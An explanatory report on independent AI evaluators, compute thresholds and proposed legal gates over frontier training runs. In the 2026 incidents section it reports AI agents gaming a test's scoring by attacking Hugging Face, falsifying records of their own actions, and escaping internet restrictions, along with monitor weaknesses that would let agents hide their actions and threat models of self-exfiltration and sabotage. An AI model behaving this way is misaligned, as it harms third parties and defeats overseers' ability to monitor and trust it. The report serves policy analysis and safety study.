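# Independent evaluators and legal power over large AI training runs

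## Evaluators, training runs and the origin of the proposal

Independent AI evaluators are organisations outside the companies that build advanced AI models. They test those models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and some also review how a company handles the risks it finds. Nearly all of this work is done under agreements that the companies are free to decline. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some company executives have proposed giving this work a legal basis. The version considered here would require an outside assessment once a company uses more than a fixed amount of computation to train a model. Stricter versions add a power to refuse permission for the training or order it to stop, and it then matters a great deal whether a private evaluator or a government agency would hold that power.

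### How a frontier model is made

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is the process that sets those numbers. The developer, the company that trains the model, starts with random values and a huge body of text. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text (a token), and the training software compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Pre-training covers trillions of tokens and runs on many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

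The pre-trained model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer therefore fine-tunes it, training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers written by people. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the recent skill of models at programming and at operating a computer unaided comes from this stage. Here, "training run" covers pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since all three change the parameters.

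During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at a given moment. Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can test, resume training from, or train in a different direction. An outsider can also test it long before training ends, but the version tested may differ from the one the company later sells. This happened with GPT-4 in early 2023. OpenAI gave the team that later became the evaluator METR several early versions, but not the one it released. OpenAI acknowledged in its own documentation, in a passage METR has since quoted, that the released version could take in longer texts and solved problems better.

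A company often puts a new model to internal use first, such as writing code or running experiments. It may release the model to customers or the public later, or may never release it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level, and several laws define the term numerically, by amount of computation.

The unit for that computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (an addition, say, or a multiplication) on numbers. For the standard kind of language model there is a serviceable rule of thumb for pre-training:

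total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so training it took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which recurs in proposals and laws, is between two and three times that amount.

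Total FLOP is different from FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip of that period, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical for training, and a large run might get 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The rule of thumb fits reinforcement learning less well, because much of the computation goes into producing attempts rather than learning from them. Whoever drafts a threshold has to decide whether to count that computation.

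### Evaluation, audit, licence

People use these words loosely, and the looseness matters once a statute is in view.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes the usual form, in which researchers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations test for capabilities, for instance in hacking or biology, and others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. A worrying result may lead the developer to add safeguards or postpone a release, but the developer decides whether to do so.

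An auditor checks a developer's conduct and claims against a stated standard, using information the public does not have. An evaluator tests the model itself, for example to find out whether it can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. The auditor would check whether the company ran the virus tests promised in its safety framework (its written rules for judging and reducing catastrophic risk), ran them before release, and reported the results honestly. A company could therefore pass an audit even if the tests showed that its model was dangerous, and could fail one even if the model was harmless.

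A licence is permission from the state to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The term is confusing in this debate because some proposals would license developers to train or release models, while others, including the FRONTIER Act, would license private bodies to carry out assessments.

METR has said that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude as an audit. It ran informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would inform the decision to release. It also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. For example, it could not fine-tune GPT-4, and OpenAI conceded that fine-tuning for particular tasks might have changed the results. METR's list of what was missing is a reasonable starting point for deciding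 what a legal regime would have to provide.

### The evaluators and their legal position

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and built an evaluations team at the center called ARC Evals. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the center, and that December it became a separate nonprofit, METR, according to METR's list of announcements. It is a charity under US tax law, based in Berkeley, California. METR says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) are on track to lose control of them. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments.

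METR's work has become closer to auditing since the GPT-4 pilots, because it now checks companies' defences and claims as well as their models' abilities. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. It has also published reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe. But the companies still decide whether to give METR access.

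Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues founded Apollo Research in London in 2023, initially as a project under the legal umbrella of the charity Rethink Priorities. Apollo focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues its own goal while hiding this from the people in charge of it. In 2024 OpenAI let Apollo test the model o1 for scheming before release.

Transluce and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) are two newer organisations that are often mentioned. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that develops tools for examining AI systems. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, started AVERI in January 2026 to work out how frontier developers should be audited, so it focuses more on writing standards than on testing models. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a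 nonprofit that lobbies for laws on independent verification, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

None of these private bodies has legal power over a training run. They cannot compel a developer to hand over a checkpoint, open its records, answer questions or stop training. They have only the rights a contract gives them, though they can withdraw and, within the contract's limits, publish their findings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". That may be slightly too strong, since developers like to cite outside tests when they launch a model, and an evaluator's refusal to take part could embarrass them. But this leverage is weak, and the developer also chooses which evaluators to invite.

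The UK's state-run AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no statutory power to demand a model from a company that refuses. Early in 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release. It employs researchers who test models, and it publishes much of what they learn. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in February 2025. It has been in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet since July 2026.

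Its American counterpart also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the institute's conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In October 2026 it became CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which are to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and evaluators, help industry write voluntary standards, and lead evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The list does not include any power to license, inspect or stop anything.

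CAISI is also poorly funded, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By early November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said anonymously that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they are right, anyone who wants the state to do the testing has to ask how independent the testers are from politicians.

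The European Union has gone further than either country. The European Commission's AI Office can request documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. METR, a private evaluator, has a contract to advise the office on methods for assessing loss-of-control risk, but the contract gives METR no authority of its own.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea that outsiders should review a training run before it starts came partly from a developer. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a company post that at some point it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems. The next month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories quoted Altman's remark and said that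 point had arrived. They asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer did. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance. The signatories also wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing hardware, and a system of auditing and certification. If the companies would not pause, the signatories wanted governments, rather than the outside experts, to impose a moratorium.

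Altman gave more detail to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He also proposed safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild. Independent experts from neither the company nor the agency would audit whether a model met those standards. He said an amount of computation would be the easiest threshold to set for licensing, but he would prefer one based on capability. Under his proposal, the auditors would have reported their findings, but only the agency could have acted on them.

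*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, gave the discussion much of its vocabulary. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote it with many co-authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued for special rules because dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, it is hard to stop people misusing a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly through theft or open publication. They concluded that a government needs a process for setting standards, a duty on developers to register and report so that regulators can see what is going on, and some means of making developers comply. Their proposed standards included scrutiny of models by outside experts, who here too would supply evidence to somebody else. For compliance, they considered self-regulation, which they thought a useful first step but not enough,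 a supervisory authority with enforcement powers, and licences for deploying a frontier model and perhaps for developing one. They offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold for deciding which models to cover.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for a law. They led the subcommittee before which Altman had testified. The framework would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a licence. Licence holders would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing and incident reporting, and the oversight body would have had the authority to audit applicants. This is the clearest case of a single agency holding all the powers, with almost no role for private evaluators. Congress did not enact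 the framework.

The companies accepted only voluntary commitments in those years. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, in part by independent experts. The promise applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, named no evaluator and attached no consequence to a bad result. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks defining the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. On paper this committed them to stopping a training run in that case, but each company was to set its own level and judge for itself whether it had reached it, and it had to take account of outside evaluations only "as appropriate". METR had helped to design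 the first policies of this type in 2023. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give the US institute access to major new models before release, again by contract.

California's legislature tried to turn some of this into duties with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The federal approach has remained officially voluntary. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had settled a framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treated the administration's framework as de facto licensing, while noting that the government had not published it and that it was unclear which models it covered. NPR reported that on 29 September six technology companies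 signed a White House document pledging, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic had already announced an arrangement for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like that of its staff. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their pledges.

### The parts of a legal regime

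Any law that gave evaluators a role in training would have to settle five matters, whichever of these proposals it started from.

- A trigger, the fact that brings a developer under the law. It could be an amount of computation, a measured capability or a planned release.
- A test. This could be an evaluation of the model, an audit of the company or both, and someone has to say in advance what counts as failing.
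- Access to whatever the test requires: checkpoints, the ability to fine-tune, internal records, staff, and enough time.
- A qualified evaluator, which means rules on competence, on independence from the developer and on who pays.
- A consequence. At the mild end this is a published report. At the other end it is a stop order, a legally binding instruction to halt or not to begin a training run, an internal use or a release, and then the law must also name who may issue it.

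In the 2023 GPT-4 pilot, a capable team with partial access tested the model. No law required the test, and no one was obliged to act on the result.

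## Why the check would fall on training, and at which points

Developers have mostly invited outside evaluators in shortly before a release. A frontier model could do harm before then, because its developer has a working version and starts using it well before any customer does. By contrast, testing a kettle before it goes on sale protects nearly everyone it could hurt, since a faulty one endangers the people who buy it.

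### METR's argument

METR argued for earlier checks in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). It warned that an AI agent working inside the company that made it could sabotage AI research, copy its own parameters to computers outside the company's control, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR thinks this could happen even during training or fine-tuning. A test just before release comes too late to catch such actions during training or internal use.

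METR notes that governments require people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. It wants the same for developers whose models could automate AI research or help someone build advanced biological weapons. If a company keeps a model secret until release, by then it has already exposed the public to a risk that people did not know about and had not accepted.

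Theft is also a risk before release, because anyone who copies a checkpoint gets the model without whatever safeguards the developer meant to add for customers. The use of models in AI research makes checks during training somewhat more urgent, since a flaw in a model that helps build its successor may matter before either reaches a customer. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

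In January 2025 all this was a forecast. There are now real cases, but as far as the published accounts show, none of the three below involved stolen parameters or sabotaged research, so those parts of the argument still rest on reasoning.

### Three incidents from 2026

In July OpenAI tested how well several of its models, including an internal one, could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some agents' tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could get a passing mark on tasks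 they could not do. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but they joined in anyway.

Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for this investigation. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. That was too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, always on a small scale.

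METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Those conclusions are good evidence of what the agents did that week, but much weaker evidence of why they were disposed to do it, because earlier incidents during training were outside the investigation's scope.

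The September incident happened during training. On the 20th, an OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. An agent then queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

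OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

A release check would have come too late in all three cases, but each called for a different remedy. In July the test was itself the dangerous activity, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have helped. Someone had to check the containment before the test began. The same need arises under any law that makes testing compulsory, because it will lead to more tests of this kind. In September the useful safeguards were secure surroundings before the run and continuous monitoring during it. For the long-running model, OpenAI needed limits on what the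 model could do for staff and a way to withdraw it quickly.

Training and testing are also harder to separate than this suggests. If an agent raises its score during reinforcement learning by breaking a rule and nobody notices, training makes the model more likely to break the rule again, and the habit may only show up in a later test. METR has therefore called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Until someone does one, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much training contributed to the July attack.

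### Four places for a gate

A gate here means a point that a developer may not pass until someone has reviewed the evidence. A law could put one before a training run, at checkpoints during it, before internal use, or before release.

Before pre-training starts, there is almost nothing to test, since the parameters are still random. A reviewer can look at the plan for the run, the security of the data centre, the results of small trial runs, and the previous model. Developers can use smaller runs to predict fairly well how good a model will be at guessing the next token, but not which new abilities will come with it. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. The previous model may therefore be a poor guide to one trained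 with five times as much.

At this point, then, a reviewer can sensibly judge the precautions, such as whether the parameters are secure against theft, whether the training environment is sealed, who is monitoring the run and what would make them stop it. METR and Redwood's exercise at OpenAI uncovered a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. A reviewer could refuse a run until the company had repaired such weaknesses, but refusing it because the finished model would be too dangerous means relying on a forecast. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Preventing anyone from building such a system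 would also require a forecast, because an official would have to recognise it before it was finished.

Anthropic has given itself a gate of this kind. It postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January, WPXI reported.

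A reinforcement learning run is much easier to review in advance than a pre-training run, because it starts from a model that has already been pre-trained. An evaluator can test that model, run a smaller version of the planned training and see what changes. A statute that says only "before training" would treat both kinds of run the same, even though a reviewer has far less evidence before pre-training.

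At checkpoints, the reviewer can test the model itself, but it is hard to decide how often to do so. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective training computation doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. ("Effective" computation counts a better training method as extra computation.) Staff were to fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred the shorter interval because a threefold increase or less might change the risks.

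Even a doubling can leave a long gap. If the number of chips stays the same, the last doubling takes half the run:

time for the last doubling = (C − C/2) / r = C / (2r)

where C is the total computation and r is the amount the chips perform per day. The whole run takes C/r days. In a two-month run, a developer could test after one month and then not again until the end. In reinforcement learning the amount of computation is a still poorer guide, because a change in the tasks or the scoring can alter a model's behaviour without much extra computation.

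At the end of November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an alternative: developers would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which a developer can calculate throughout pre-training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Missing those gains is a serious flaw because so much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

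A reviewer at a checkpoint could let training continue, add conditions, send the developer back to an earlier checkpoint or recommend a halt, though who could legally order a halt is a separate matter. Checkpoint reviews would not have caught the September escape, which happened in the middle of a run, so training needs continuous monitoring as well as checkpoints.

Before internal use, a reviewer can examine a finished or nearly finished model, along with test results and a record of its behaviour in training. The reviewer can also approve the model with restrictions. OpenAI's employees can give internal models access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policies. A reviewer could allow some of these and refuse others, or allow ordinary office work but keep the model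 out of AI research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), which suggests how much delay a company will accept voluntarily.

OpenAI's existing rules cover this stage unevenly. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches "High" capability. The requirement extends to development only at the next level, "Critical", where it applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers models used outside the company but only some risks from models used internally. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's proposal would close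 this gap by requiring a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.

The reviewer has the most evidence just before release, including the final model, the safeguards that customers will meet, and perhaps months of staff experience. The possible decisions include a general release, a release to selected users, a version with some functions blocked, or no release. In September, OpenAI made its own decision at this point and dropped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and had acted without asking for permission. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI still hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning. A check at release can do no more than this decision did, which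 was to keep the product from customers while the company kept the underlying model.

### Safety cases and OpenAI's pauses

At any of these gates, someone has to make a decision based on test results. Several developers and researchers favour using a safety case for this. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace it to safety-critical industries. The developer bears the burden of proof and has to explain why an activity is safe. A reviewer can then challenge each step of the argument, which is harder to do with a table of scores. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea from deployment to development, including training and fine-tuning.

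OpenAI addressed this on 29 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and have three parts, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

- Alignment: developers should clean up training tasks, penalise attempts to cheat the scoring, and set limits on how far a model may recognise that it is being tested before they block further progress.
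- Containment: developers should use checkpoints from the run to attack the training environment and find its weak points, after first analysing whether this is safe.
- Monitoring: developers should watch agents live, with a system that can pause a run automatically, and keep records that agents cannot alter.

The demand for unalterable records makes sense after July. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This suggests the document is closer to a list of good practices than to a finished safety case, which would have to argue that, with these measures in place, a particular run was safe enough to begin.

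OpenAI had already held back training twice. In August it said that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and tested them with attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs produced evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI later said that this run stayed on hold until 28 August. The hold resembles the gate described above, which comes before a reinforcement learning run, but the company acted as its own reviewer.

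The pause after the September escape was wider, covering both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted 11 days, IT之家 reported. Before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

These pauses show that a developer can interrupt frontier training once it has begun, which answers one practical objection. OpenAI now says it can cut off further model output in its research work within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. Business Today reported that OpenAI also replayed the July attack against its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing the system on an attack it already knew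 about.

Since November OpenAI has described a standing arrangement with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names an internal advisory group that may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that may oversee them. The structure is sensible, and lawmakers could borrow much of it. But OpenAI still decides what evidence is enough, and it could drop the arrangement next year. Both of its training pauses followed an incident, whereas a legal check would apply on schedule, even to a developer that had not yet had an incident.

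### The case for regulating use instead

Many people think checks should fall on use instead of training, because a model does harm only when someone uses it, and the same model may be harmless in a school and dangerous in a power station. Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, complaining that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. Rules on use also spare the many research runs that never lead to a product. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model gives the objection some support, since limited use exposed failures that earlier tests had missed, and demanding requirements before any use could have delayed that discovery.

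The best reply is that "use" begins much earlier than the objection assumes. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they were acting on another company's computers, and no customer was involved. The Straits Times reported that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Reinforcement learning also involves use in the ordinary sense, because the model attempts tasks, often with software tools and sometimes for hours. A law that regulated use consistently would have to cover tests, staff use and much of training. It could still let a developer start with limited access and widen it as evidence came in, which is roughly what OpenAI did with the long-running model.

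The objection is stronger against a gate before pre-training. During pre-training, the model is only learning to predict text and has no tools to act with. The remaining reasons for a gate are that the model could be stolen and that secure systems are easier to build before a run than during it. These reasons justify inspecting a developer's security and asking for a plan, but not asking an evaluator to certify the safety of a model that doesn't exist yet.

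## How compute thresholds decide which runs are covered

Companies, universities and hobbyists start a great many training runs, so lawmakers who want a check on training have to pick out the few runs that justify one. Most have used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply.

### Why lawmakers chose computation

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before training starts. A developer has to reserve chips for a frontier run well in advance, so it knows roughly how much computation the run will use, but not what the finished model will be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, adds that computation is a number rather than a judgement, that a regulator can verify it after training, and that training a cutting-edge model requires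 a lot of it.

Computation also roughly tracks ability. As developers increase it, along with parameters and data, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve. Practical skills improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can make steady improvement look sudden. Even if they are right, a regulator would still face a jump, because complete success is what matters for a cyberattack or a pathogen.

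A high threshold also exempts small developers, such as university departments, because they can't afford runs that large. On chips capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $140 million, before staff, data and failed runs.

Compute thresholds work badly for narrow scientific models. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little computation compared with a frontier language model. MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, found tens of thousands of candidate poisons in under six hours once researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first government measure to use a compute threshold, therefore set a lower threshold for biological models.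 Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that regulators should use a threshold to choose which models to examine more closely, and that crossing it is not evidence that a model is dangerous.

### Counting the operations

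A developer can estimate a training run's total compute from the model or from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow both methods.

The calculation from the model uses the rule of thumb for pre-training given earlier. For a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters (500 billion) and 3.3 × 10^13 training tokens (33 trillion):

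C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

The calculation from the hardware multiplies the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the share of that speed achieved in practice (utilisation) and the time in seconds:

C = chips × speed × utilisation × time

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second, performs 8 × 10^18 FLOP a second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 145 days (1.25 × 10^7 seconds).

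Developers often keep the parameter and token counts secret, so outsiders usually have to rely on the hardware method. Its weak point is utilisation. The same run would take 193 days at 30% utilisation instead of 40%.

The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, actually use 1.04 × 10^25, which is just over the EU threshold, and still meet the accuracy rule. In its guidelines, the Commission addresses this by asking companies that expect to stay below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use throughout the model's life.

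Deciding which computation belongs in the total is harder. The Commission's general rule is that a developer should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training examples written by a model). If a company generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. By the same reasoning, it should count all the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, including those it learns nothing from.

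When counting compute toward the threshold, developers may leave out safety tests, experiments that only informed staff, and the training of separate models that score the main model's attempts. Exempting safety tests is sensible because a company close to the threshold would otherwise have a reason to test less.

All operations count equally toward the threshold, whatever their numerical precision. Chips can perform low-precision operations faster, so a developer that switches to lower precision may reach a larger total in the same time without getting a better model.

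### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act and three American state laws use compute thresholds. So does the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Law or bill | Training computation | Test of company size |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
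| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP, counted in the same way | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Apparently the same as California's |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10^26 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
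| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | The same | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one and applies regardless of the company's size. Above it, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must assess and reduce that risk. The provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers them part of managing a risk that still exists. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter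 duties for its provider.

This year's amendments to the AI Act postponed some requirements but not those for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules for these models.

The FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsors are Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Any company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, or has started to, is a frontier developer, so the first duties can begin while a run is still under way. The company becomes a large or very large developer if it meets both financial tests, which cover the previous 36 months and are reapplied on the first of every month. A company in a higher tier keeps all the duties of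 the tiers below, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier.

These figures could change. Politico has reported that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The financial tests have already changed once. The draft the two circulated in June had a single financial test, annual revenue above $500 million (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

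### Two invented companies

Suppose a company called Larch sells a chatbot and access to its models. Over 36 months it has earned $9 billion in revenue and spent $14 billion developing AI, and it has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Larch passes both tests for the top tier, so it is a very large developer and has to hire a licensed verifier.

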